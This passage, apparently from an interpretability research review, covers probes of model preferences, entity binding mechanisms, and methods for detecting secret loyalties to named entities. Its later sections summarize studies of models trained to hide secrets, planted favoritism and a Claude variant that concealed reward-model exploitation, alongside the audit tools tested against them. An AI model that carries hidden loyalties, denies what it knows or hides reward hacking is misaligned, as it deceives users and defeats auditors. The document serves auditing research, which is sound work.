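| Slope a | Difference d | Exchange rate | Chooses one life in the second country over one in the first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
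| 1 | 2.3 | 10 to 1 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 10 to 1 | 56% |

In the second case, the model hardly prefers either country but is nearly indifferent to the number of lives. An extreme exchange rate can therefore reflect this indifference more than a strong preference for one country.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from the model's hidden state. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. But the outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, so a probe could do well by detecting how good or bad an event is in general. The probes' success is therefore weak evidence that a model stores a value for any particular person or state, and it doesn't show that the model uses the probe's direction when choosing.

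### How stable the rankings are

Superficial changes had little effect on the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Rankings stayed similar across seven languages and when the questions had typing errors, different wordings or different option labels. They also stayed similar when a long software task came before the question.

Some models always picked the same letter when they had no clear preference. Averaging over both orders of the options turns this into a 50–50 choice, which made the fitted utilities more accurate. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that picking one letter is how models express indifference when they can't state it.

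If so, it makes sense to let them say so. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) did this in *Randomness, Not Representation*, and high-level findings from *Utility Engineering* did not replicate. In a separate test of five models on survey questions, reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of words often changed the results by more than the typical difference between human respondents from different countries.

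How a model ranks countries can also depend on the purpose of the text it is writing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models compare 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes" or is more democratic. The models made these comparisons with no stated purpose and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. For 77% of country-trait pairs, the country's rank differed significantly between at least two of these settings. All five models were more favorable to richer countries than their own average when the question had no stated purpose, and less favorable when writing video scripts.

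In a second experiment, on 50 outcomes, the broad order of the categories stayed the same, but the exchange rates between outcomes changed by a median factor of 2.47. A change that large could easily reverse a twofold gap, though it wouldn't by itself reverse a tenfold one. Some of the changes may come from models imitating what a Reddit user or video maker would say, rather than from a change in any preferences of their own.

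Other studies suggest that models' short answers may not predict their long answers or how well they work on tasks. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values that models expressed in short and long answers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), models were told that success at a task would bring about an outcome they had ranked high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake detected no difference in the quality of the work, although other cues in the prompt could change that quality.

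Forced choices remain useful because they get answers where models would otherwise hedge, as the film-preference study *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues. But a model that picks a famous film may only be repeating the critics' opinion, and the same problem arises with politicians.

### Testing one politician

To separate reputation from preference, a researcher would have to measure both the valence a model represents at a politician's name and the model's choices about the same politician. These studies have done parts of this, but on different material. The studies of sentiment and emotion directions used general text, and the hidden-valence study used invented labels. The choice experiments used real countries and people, but their probes covered outcomes of every kind.

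The experiment could begin by measuring Angela Merkel's reputation. The researcher would ask the model, "What percentage of people approved of Angela Merkel's work as chancellor?", and similar questions about many other former leaders. Suppose the model rates Jacinda Ardern the same as Merkel and François Hollande much lower.

The next prompt would test preference: "Angela Merkel and Jacinda Ardern need the same treatment equally urgently. One appointment is left. Who should get it?" The model would have to answer with one of the names or "no preference". The researcher would vary the order of the names, the wording and the type of decision, and repeat the test with Hollande.

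To test context, the researcher would put a paragraph praising or criticizing Merkel before a neutral sentence that names her.

The valence score at her name should then behave differently depending on what it measures.

| Test | If the score reflects context | If it reflects reputation | If it reflects preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score after praise or criticism | Differs strongly | Similar | Similar |
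| Score with no text before the name | Near the average for leaders | Level with Ardern, above Hollande | Above both |
| Merkel or Ardern | No preference | No preference | Merkel |
| Merkel or Hollande | No preference | No preference, or Merkel if admiration affects choices | Merkel |

The choice between Merkel and Ardern is the most informative, because a general tendency to favor admired people can't explain a preference for one of two equally admired leaders. Political leaning could still explain it, since Merkel is a conservative and Ardern a social democrat. The researcher would need equally admired leaders from both the left and the right, and enough of them to show how much such choices ordinarily vary.

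Ablating the direction at Merkel's name would then test whether the model uses it to represent preference or reputation. If it represents preference, the choice between her and Ardern should become more even, and the approval estimate should not change. If it represents reputation, the approval estimate should move towards the average for other leaders, and the choice between two equally admired leaders should stay even.

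## How does a model keep several entities apart within one text?

If a user praises Angela Merkel, criticizes Jacinda Ardern and then asks about one of them, the model has to connect each judgment with the right person. The same problem arises in simpler text, such as "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome. Where does Bob live?"

To answer this question, the model has to record who lives where as it reads, and it does this in its hidden states. Researchers call this *binding*. The model's weights may contain facts about Rome and about famous people called Bob, but they can't supply the answer because this Bob exists only in the text. If the two cities were swapped in the text, the right answer would be "Paris", although the weights would be the same.

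Information never moves from a later token to an earlier one, so the state on "Bob" can't contain "Rome", which comes later, but the state on "Rome" could contain "Bob". Or both states could carry a common mark that lets the model match them when it reaches the question.

### A shared index

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence for a shared mark. They mainly tested the 30-billion-weight version of Meta's original LLaMA. In a typical text, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. The model was then asked which city one of them lives in. Because the text named neither city, the model had to recall the capital as well as bind each person to the right country.

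On their account, the model gives each pair an index k, called a *binding ID*, and adds a vector for that index to both states:

state on the name = f(name) + b(k)

state on the country = g(country) + c(k)

The vectors f and g represent the name and the country themselves. The vectors b(k) and c(k) can differ from each other, as long as the model can match them. To answer a question about Bob, the model selects the country whose index k matches his.

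This account makes two predictions:

- *Factorizability:* Each state contains only its own content and its index. Replacing the state on "France" with the state on "Italy" from the first pair of another text should therefore move Alice to Rome and leave Bob in Bangkok.
- *Position independence:* The model matches indices rather than places in the text, so exchanging the positions of two states should not change the answers.

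Feng and Steinhardt tested factorizability with activation patching. They copied a token's states at every layer from a second text and held the other tokens' states fixed. In the table, the second text places Carol in the capital of Italy. To test position independence, they changed the position that attention assigns to a state.

| Change | Question | Predicted | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
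| None | Alice | Paris | Paris |
| "Italy" replaces "France" | Alice | Rome | Rome |
| "Italy" replaces "France" | Bob | Bangkok | Bangkok |
| "Carol" and "Italy" replace "Alice" and "France" | Carol | Rome | Rome |
| "Carol" and "Italy" replace "Alice" and "France" | Alice | No clear answer | Roughly equal probabilities |
| The two names exchange positions | Alice | Paris | Almost no change |
| The two countries exchange positions | Alice | Paris | Small change in probabilities |

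The second row is evidence against the model storing the name directly. If the state on "Italy" contained "Carol", the model should have had trouble connecting it with Alice.

The small change in the last row reflects a general bias, since the model gave countries in later positions a higher probability no matter which person the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt corrected their accuracy figures for such biases by subtracting each answer's median score.

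### Moving only the index

If the index is a separate vector, an experimenter should be able to reassign a city to another person without changing which city it is. Suppose the model's state at each city's name has three numbers. The first two identify the city, and the third is the index, which is −1 for Alice and her city and 1 for Bob and his. The model multiplies the person's index by each city's index and chooses the city with the higher result.

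| | State on "Paris" | State on "Rome" | Answer for Bob |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | (1, 0, −1) | (0, 1, 1) | Rome |
| After the change | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, −1) | Paris |

The change adds d = (0, 0, 2) to the state on "Paris" and subtracts it from the state on "Rome". An experimenter can find d without knowing which number holds the index, by averaging states over texts in which each city comes first half the time. The average state is (0.5, 0.5, −1) for first cities and (0.5, 0.5, 1) for second ones. Subtracting the first average from the second cancels the numbers that identify the cities and leaves (0, 0, 2).

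Feng and Steinhardt estimated such differences from 500 samples and applied them to LLaMA. The table shows how often the model still preferred the answer the original text supports.

| Index vectors exchanged between | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 99% | 100% |
| The two countries | 0% | 3% |
| The two names | 0% | 1% |
| The names and the countries | 97% | 99% |

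Swapping the index on both the names and the countries restored the original match. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The score compares only the two cities that fit the text, so a score near zero means the model preferred the other person's city, but it might still have written something else.

The same method worked when the text listed both names before both countries, and when each statement linked a name, a country and a hobby. It also worked in other LLaMA and Pythia models, and the results matched the predictions more closely in larger models.

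However, models don't always use an index. In a test with Tulu-13b, a LLaMA model trained further to follow instructions, the text assigned letters to options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive". When only the states at the end of each option were replaced with those from a text with the letters swapped, the model's choice of letters almost completely reversed. Those states evidently contained the letters themselves.

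### The order of mention

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found evidence that the index is the order in which the text mentions each pair, not an arbitrary label. They gave Llama 2 7B lists of seven objects in seven boxes, each ending with an unfinished sentence such as "Box Q contains the". In middle layers, the states on the box letters in these unfinished sentences lay roughly along one direction, in the order in which the text had first mentioned the boxes.

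They then moved the state on the first box's letter along this direction in equal steps. In one list, the boxes held, in order, a letter, a boot, a fan, a crown, a guitar, a bag and a watch.

| Steps added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer for the first box | letter | boot | fan | crown | guitar | watch | watch |

The answer moves down the list but skips the bag. Dai and colleagues say such jumps happen because each position in the list covers a range along the direction, so a step of fixed size can stay within a range or pass over one. Across 1,000 lists, the score for each object peaked at roughly the expected number of steps. Other models, including Llama 3 8B, Qwen1.5 and Pythia, had a similar direction.

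This adds an order to the index in the original account, so that neighboring values are similar. It fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding that LLaMA 13B could also use mixtures of index vectors but answered at chance level when two vectors were too close together.

Order of mention is also compatible with position independence, because Feng and Steinhardt moved the states after the model had computed them, when each state could already include its place in the order. Order of mention differs from token position, since adding filler words at the start of a text changes the position of every box but not their order. In lists with one object per box, though, a pair's index always matches its order of mention, so the editing experiment can't show that every index is an order of mention.

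### Finding the answer in two steps

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how larger models use this order. They studied Llama 3 70B in most detail, along with Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B. In their stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

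They describe the process in Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, as follows:

1. The states on "Carla" and "cup" record that each came second of its kind. By layers 33 to 38, attention has copied this information to the state on "coffee", which also records that coffee was the second drink.
2. When the question names Carla and the cup, attention brings their places in the order to the final token. The model matches them with the record on "coffee" and retrieves only the drink's place, "second".
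3. Between layers 52 and 56, the final token uses that place to retrieve the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a *lookback*. A *pointer* at the later token matches an *address* at an earlier one, and attention then copies the information stored with the address to the later token.

One experiment suggests that the model retrieves a drink's place in the order before it retrieves the word itself. They prepared a second story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, then copied the state on the final token from this story into the original. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so the state contained the word. When they copied it in layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories. The copied state apparently pointed to the first drink, which was beer in the original story.

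The experiments used 80 stories whose questions the model answered correctly without intervention. They explain how the model succeeds on such stories but don't measure how often it succeeds. Each story had only two characters, so the experiments also can't show whether lookup by order works in a longer list.

### Position, words and direct pointers

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups of entities and found that order alone is not enough. They studied nine Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 2 to 72 billion weights, and identified three ways to retrieve an answer:

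- *Positional:* find the group by its place in the list.
- *Lexical:* find the group that contains the word in the question.
- *Reflexive:* follow a direct pointer to the answer, which the model has picked up from the word in the question.

These normally lead to the same answer, so the researchers built pairs of texts to separate them. In the original text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the other text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the final token's state from the other text into the original, just before the layer at which the model retrieves the answer.

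| What the copied state mainly contains | Answer in the original text |
| --- | --- |
| The second place in the list | jam |
| The name "Ann" | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | tea |

In Gemma 2 2B with 20 groups, position almost entirely determined the answer when it indicated the first or last group. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the indicated one, which suggests that the model's record of position was imprecise. The lexical and reflexive signals each favored a single group.

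The lexical signal was stronger when the answer came last in its group, and the reflexive signal was stronger when the answer came first. This is because the model reads from left to right. If the text is "Tim loves tea" and the question is "Who loves tea?", the state on "Tim" can't contain "tea", which comes later. But the state on "tea" can contain a pointer back to "Tim", which the model can use to answer the question.

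A pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from the word "pie" itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore repeated the test with "cod" as the other text's answer, which the original text doesn't contain. The copied state did not make the model answer "cod", but a state copied from one layer later did. The earlier state evidently contained a pointer whose target was missing from the original text.

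They summarized the mixture in a formula for the score of group i:

score(i) = w · N(i; p, σ²) + u · [i = q] + v · [i = r]

Here p, q and r are the groups indicated by position, by the word in the question and by the direct pointer, respectively. N is a normal curve centered on p with a width σ that depends on the place in the list. Each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights u and v also vary with the group.

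For Gemma 2 2B, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities under intervention, where 1 means identical. This score does not measure how often the model answers correctly. A formula that chose only the exact group indicated by position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability. Position alone averaged about 0.76 when the formula could spread probability to nearby groups. Much of the improvement from 0.44 to 0.95 therefore comes from describing position more realistically, and the rest comes from the lexical and reflexive signals.

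Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, found separate encodings of order and word identity in attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. With nine objects in nine boxes, order usually occupied two or three dimensions and the object's identity nine or ten. Swapping either encoding between two boxes moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Random changes of the same size had a negligible effect.

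Training data may also affect how much a model relies on position or content to keep entities apart. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) compared models trained only on text with models also trained on images, using texts with up to eight objects. The text-only models relied on position, while the others mainly matched content.

### More entities and longer texts

Models rely less on position for the middle of a list as the list grows. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also inserted irrelevant sentences between the groups. The mixture in Gemma 2 2B changed little until the text was about ten times longer. With more filler, the lexical signal weakened. At 10,000 tokens of filler, the record of position had almost disappeared for every group in the first half of the list except the first. The researchers suggest this might explain why models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

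Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) measured how many entities a model can keep apart, testing 30 open models with up to 12 billion weights (*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*). They gave each model a list of names, each paired with a task, then asked for one person's task. They defined a model's capacity as the number of pairs at which its accuracy fell below halfway between its accuracy with one pair and chance (4%).

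| Models | Capacity in pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Median of models with pre-2023 training methods | 3 |
| Median of models with newer training methods | 16 |
| Pythia, 410 million to 12 billion weights | 3 to 6 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | At least 24 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 16 |

Size alone evidently doesn't explain capacity, since larger Pythia models hardly did better than smaller ones. A model with a capacity of 16 has lost about half of its advantage over chance by the time it has to remember 16 pairs, so it doesn't remember all of them reliably.

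Irrelevant text made the task much harder. With eight pairs and no filler, eight of the models got between 27% and 96% right. With 256 tokens of filler before the question, the same eight got between 10% and 31% right. In seven models, a pair's position in the list helped predict errors, while similarity between the models' internal states at the names added almost nothing. A model may therefore confuse two politicians in a long text because of where the text mentions them rather than how similar its representations of them are. The study comes from a company and has not yet passed peer review, and the models it tested are much smaller than the leading ones of 2026.

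Facts within a text can also change, as when Bob moves from Rome to Oslo. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that models tend to gather the relevant information when a question requires it, rather than updating a complete record after every change. An experimenter who measures the model's internal state at Bob's name before the question might therefore not find his new city there, even if the model can name it correctly when asked.

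### Roles that any name can fill

Binding lets a model use facts that hold only within one text. One contract may make Siemens the client and Bosch the operator, and another may reverse the roles. Unlike "the US president", "the client" has no usual holder for the model to learn in training. If the model represents roles the way it represents cities, the role and the firm have separate representations with matching indices. Giving Bosch the index that matches "the client" should then make it the client without changing what the model learned about either firm in training.

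None of these studies directly tests a role such as "the client", but several results make the idea plausible. Feng and Steinhardt tested index vectors on texts with three people and three countries. Vectors from the same task gave 88% accuracy, and vectors from texts about which food each person likes gave 80%. Random vectors gave 31%, about the same as guessing. The index is thus largely independent of both the names and the kind of fact. Lee and colleagues found their order encoding using one set of objects and could still use it to shift attention when the question named other objects.

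In the closest test, Feng and Steinhardt gave LLaMA short biographies of two people and asked for one person's occupation. As predicted, replacing the model's internal state at a name could transfer an occupation to a new name. But the model had to infer the occupation from a description, whereas a contract assigns its roles explicitly. The experiment also didn't isolate a representation of the occupation itself.

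A direct test would have to separate the role from the order of mention, which these four texts do:

| Text | Place of Siemens | Role of Siemens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The client is Siemens. The operator is Bosch. | First | Client |
| The operator is Siemens. The client is Bosch. | First | Operator |
| The operator is Bosch. The client is Siemens. | Second | Client |
| The client is Bosch. The operator is Siemens. | Second | Operator |

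A researcher could add a neutral sentence that names Siemens again and record the model's internal state at that mention, away from the word "client". Subtracting the average state when Siemens is the operator from the average when it is the client would cancel the effects of the name and the order of mention. If the same difference appeared for many other firms, it could represent the role. Swapping it between Siemens and Bosch should then change the model's answer to "Who ordered the work?" but not to "Where is Siemens based?"

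Even if the researcher found no such difference, the model might still represent the role, for example in the state at "client", and connect it with Siemens only when a question requires it. The researcher would therefore also have to examine the states after the question.

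## How unusual must an entity look before it counts as treated specially?

Suppose a researcher measures a model's internal response to 10,000 names, and Siemens gets one of the highest scores. The model may favor Siemens, or its training text may have mentioned the company often. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* proposes looking for an entity that has a special influence on the model's actions, compared with control entities, but notes that this may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge about the entity.

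*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a commercial model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The evidence in that case was the model's behavior. A strong or distinctive representation shows only that the model distinguishes an entity from others, which it must do to answer questions about it.

### Ordinary reasons for a high score

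At least five properties can change an entity's score without any favoritism.

| Property | How it can affect the score | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fame | Famous entities produce stronger familiarity signals and more often have their own SAE feature | Entities with a similar number of mentions in the training text, or similar page views if the text is secret |
| Name length | The model may need more layers to join a longer name | Names with the same number of tokens |
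| Type | Some models respond differently to people and cities, as when Gemma 4 declines questions | Politicians for a politician, carmakers for a carmaker |
| Reputation | A valence score may reflect how much other people admire the entity | Entities with the same approval rating, according to the model |
| Language | The model may recall less about an entity under its Japanese name | All names and sentences in one language, then the whole comparison again in another |

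It's hard to match entities on all of these properties at once. Even with English names only, dividing the other four properties into five bands each gives 625 combinations, with an average of 16 entities in each. The most famous entities may have no match, since no other state gets as much attention in English text as the United States. The researcher could instead fit a regression that predicts the score from these properties, then measure how far each entity's score is from its prediction. But for an entity as extreme as the United States, that prediction depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

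Controls can also be too similar to the entity being tested. If a model favors all German companies, comparing Siemens only with other German companies will hide the favoritism. The researcher therefore needs several control groups, such as German companies in other industries and industrial companies from other countries.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained a model to favor one politician and tested it with that politician's name and, as matched controls, four others. Their tests detected the favoritism in 18% of attempts with the favored politician's name and 4% to 8% with the other names.

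### About 13 false alarms in 10,000

If the scores follow a normal distribution, an entity has a 0.00135 probability of scoring more than three standard deviations above the mean. Among 10,000 entities, about 13 will therefore score that high even if the model treats none of them specially.

| Threshold | Entities above it by chance, out of 10,000 |
| --- | --- |
| 2 standard deviations | 228 |
| 3 | 13.5 |
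| 4 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.003 |

Among 10,000 entities, the highest score is typically almost four standard deviations above the mean, so Siemens could rank first by chance.

The number of false alarms also grows with the number of measurements. If the researcher tries 20 unrelated probes, about 270 scores will exceed three standard deviations by chance. Trying several layers also adds false alarms, but fewer, because neighboring layers give related results.

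With a single probe, a threshold of about 4.4 would leave only a 5% chance of any false alarms, but it would miss most real cases if the effect is moderate. For example, if special treatment raises an average entity's score by three standard deviations, that entity has a 50% chance of passing a threshold of 3 but only about an 8% chance of passing 4.4.

Real scores may not follow a normal distribution either. Suppose 9,500 obscure entities have an average score of 0 and 500 famous ones have an average of 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Together they have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1.09, so the three-standard-deviation threshold is 3.37. About 46 entities exceed it, 42 of them famous, so the threshold mostly identifies fame rather than special treatment. Comparing each entity with its own group instead brings the total back to about 13, of which fewer than one,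 on average, is famous.

### Checking the candidates

A low threshold is reasonable if the researcher then retests the candidates. The researcher can first compare entities within matched groups, then test the candidates on new prompts that were not used to select them. An entity may have scored highly because the original wording happened to suit its name. If half the variance in the scores comes from the particular prompts, on average fewer than one of the 13 false alarms would exceed three standard deviations again.

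If the differences between entities are entirely stable, however, all 13 will pass again. For example, new prompts can't correct for a name that is also an everyday word. The researcher could then choose 20 close controls for each remaining candidate and rank all 21 entities on the new prompts. An entity no different from its controls ranks first about 4.8% of the time. This test is useful for checking a few candidates but not for screening, since about 476 of 10,000 ordinary entities would rank first in their own group.

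An intervention tests whether the unusual score is related to the model's choices. Suppose the model picks Siemens in 70% of invented tenders against equally good bidders, while each control company wins about half of its tenders. The researcher removes the suspected direction from the model's internal state at the name "Siemens" and repeats the tenders. If Siemens now wins about half, and equally large changes along random directions have little effect, the model was probably using that direction to favor Siemens. The researcher should also remove the direction at the control companies' names to check whether it affects how the model chooses any supplier.

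The tenders must specify price and quality, or the model may be choosing Siemens because of what it learned in training about the company's products. If the intervention has no effect, the preference may still be real, since models often have backup paths that can produce the same choice.

### Scores that change during a conversation

These comparisons assume that a direction keeps its meaning from one measurement to the next. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that it may not. They trained a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B to distinguish factual from false answers to yes-or-no questions, using the state at "Yes" or "No". For each set of questions, they calculated a margin:

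margin = Σ [score of the factual answer − score of the false answer]

The sum is positive if the probe generally scores factual answers higher than false ones, and negative if it generally does the reverse. For example, scores of 2 for the factual answer and −1 for the false one add 3 to the sum. If the scores later become −1 and 1, they add −2.

The margin turned negative after a short prompt in which the user declared it "opposite day" and asked for false answers. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe was detecting which answer suited the instructions rather than which was true, so they trained a new probe that also had to work under opposite-day instructions.

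Even the new probe failed in longer conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness. In the other, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's own answers changed too:

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakra conversation |
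| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | 0% |

Replaying a scripted conversation had much the same effect as having Gemma write the conversation itself. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the representations switched back and forth with the side the model was taking. Stories had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations adapt to the role the model is playing, which fits these results better than a lasting change in the model's knowledge.

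The changes were somewhat weaker in Gemma 3 12B and small in Gemma 3 4B. Qwen3 14B also reversed on opposite day, but it answered the harder questions too unreliably for the other tests. In separate steering experiments, the same intervention could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

The study used only a few conversations and tested factuality and ethics, not named entities. Still, it gives a reason to measure Siemens and its controls at the same point in the same conversation. If a user has spent ten messages praising Siemens, the researcher should also run the conversation with "Bosch" in place of "Siemens" throughout. If the measurement rises for both companies, the increase would be due to the praise.

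### Personas that reverse good and bad

A single instruction can also change how a model evaluates things. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat, a conservative Republican or a helpful assistant, or gave it no instruction. For each of 9,493 common words, they prompted the model for associations with the word and recorded the hidden state at the end of the prompt. They then measured each word's position on two scales, one from bad to good and the other from conservative to liberal.

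| Instruction | Relation between the scales | Strength of correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 0.02 |
| Helpful assistant | Liberal words slightly closer to "good" | 0.21 |
| Liberal Democrat | Liberal words closer to "good" | 0.75 |
| Conservative Republican | Conservative words closer to "good" | 0.79 |

Seven other models, with 4 to 70 billion weights, changed in similar ways. The differences between the two political personas also correlated with the differences between simple word vectors trained on liberal and on conservative texts, averaging 0.64 across the eight models.

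These figures probably overstate how much a persona changes the model's internal state on the word itself. At the end of the prompt, the state already reflects the answer the model is about to give, and a liberal persona would give a different answer about "conservative". Averaging over all the tokens after the persona instruction gave nearly the same pattern of differences, but about half as large. Kozlowski and colleagues also rebuilt both scales for each persona, so the correlations reflect changes in the scales as well as in how the model represents the words.

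A second experiment avoided that problem by keeping the probes fixed. The researchers trained three kinds of probe for truth and three for morality on uncontroversial statements with no persona, then applied them to controversial statements under liberal and conservative personas. For moral positions that conservatives usually support, the median probability of "acceptable" ranged across probes from 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and from 67% to 97% under the conservative one. Because the same probes were used for both personas, the difference must come from changes in the hidden states.

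The same probes remained highly accurate on uncontroversial statements under both personas, although one truth probe fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona. A researcher who tested the probes only on ordinary facts and simple moral questions could easily miss the problem. The same could happen with a valence probe for politicians. If Angela Merkel scores high under a conservative persona and low under a liberal one, the researcher has probably measured the persona. It would be more informative if she scored above equally admired leaders from both sides under every persona.

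### Finding a secret that researchers planted

In an ordinary model, nobody knows whether a suspicious score is a false alarm. Researchers can get around this by training a secret into a model and testing whether their tools find it.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. The secrets were a word such as "gold", an encoded instruction and the user's gender, none of which is a named entity. A smaller model then tried to guess the secret from the trained model's responses, with or without another tool.

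The most effective tools made the model continue a text that had already begun to reveal the secret, for example by starting its answer with "My secret is:". This *prefilling* and a similar method, in which the model writes the user's next message, succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. (Guessing the gender would succeed half the time.) In these two settings, tools that read hidden states, including SAEs and the logit lens, also did better than the baseline of seeing only the prompt and response, but by a smaller margin. When the researchers asked about the secret word directly, almost none of the tools worked.

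Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question about a secret without using the secret internally, so the hidden state may not contain it. Likewise, a model that favors a company may represent that preference when it chooses between bidders, but not when someone asks whether it has one.

The researchers also ran the hidden-state tools on the original model, which had no secret. The results generally didn't help the guesser and sometimes misled it, except with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers had trained the models for the word and the user's gender almost entirely on material related to the secret, which made the word unrealistically easy to read from hidden states. For the final version, they added ten times as much unrelated conversation.

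Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, came closer to testing for favored entities. They planted 14 behaviors in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. One behavior was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and another was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per investigation. The table shows how often at least one guess was right, across all 14 behaviors.

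| Tools | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Conversation and automated sampling of user messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation and automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Conversation and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The agent rarely discovered the favoritism towards Anthropic researchers through conversation alone, and no tool that used hidden states helped. With automated sampling of user messages, it found the favoritism in 15 of 16 investigations of one model and 14 of 16 of another. The models generated messages from fictional users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This led the agent to compare how the models treated researchers from different companies, which confirmed the favoritism.

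Steering towards honesty did worse than no tool because the steered models often produced false confessions, which the agent then pursued. The success rates don't fully account for such errors, since an investigation with one right guess and nine wrong ones counts as a success. Every model in the calculation had a planted behavior, so the results don't show how often the agent would report that an ordinary model favors Russia. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that narrow training may leave clearer traces than a preference that develops gradually.

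### Turning hidden states into text

Someone has to interpret the numbers or features that probes and SAEs produce. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to describe hidden states in words. Their *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two language models that start as copies of the model being studied.

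1. The *verbalizer* receives a hidden state h and writes a short description of it.
2. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the state.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖², and trains the reconstructor to reduce the same error.

Both models are first trained on summaries of texts, because otherwise the verbalizer produces nonsense. The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the hidden states. Training rewards a description for being useful to the reconstructor, but doesn't directly reward it for being true.

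The researchers tested an NLA on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a planted objective. The model's training included invented documents about an Oxford study of errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The model had learned to exploit these supposed errors, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. Its objective was general rather than loyalty to a named entity, although the NLA's descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study.

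An auditing agent succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned about these errors as a documented phenomenon. Agents with an NLA could do this without access to the training data, and they also outperformed the baseline when both had full access. SAEs didn't reliably help in either case. Agents that could search only the early training text, which contained the invented documents, did well, and an NLA didn't improve their results.

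The verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented study. Its mentions of the study might have come from that knowledge rather than from the hidden state. Running the same NLA on states from the original Claude 3.5 Haiku would help separate these explanations. The output also depended on the layer. Text from an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned errors in reward models, while text from one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular habits that resulted from those errors.

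NLAs often get names wrong, which is their main weakness for someone looking for a favored entity. On a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighboring tokens were more likely to be true.

Comparing names can also help. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 unexpectedly answered English questions in other languages, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted mentions of languages in the NLA's descriptions. In all five conversations they studied, the language of the eventual answer appeared in the descriptions long before the model used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. If "Siemens" kept appearing in descriptions of a model's internal states during tenders, the researcher could compare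 its count with those for Bosch and other bidders.

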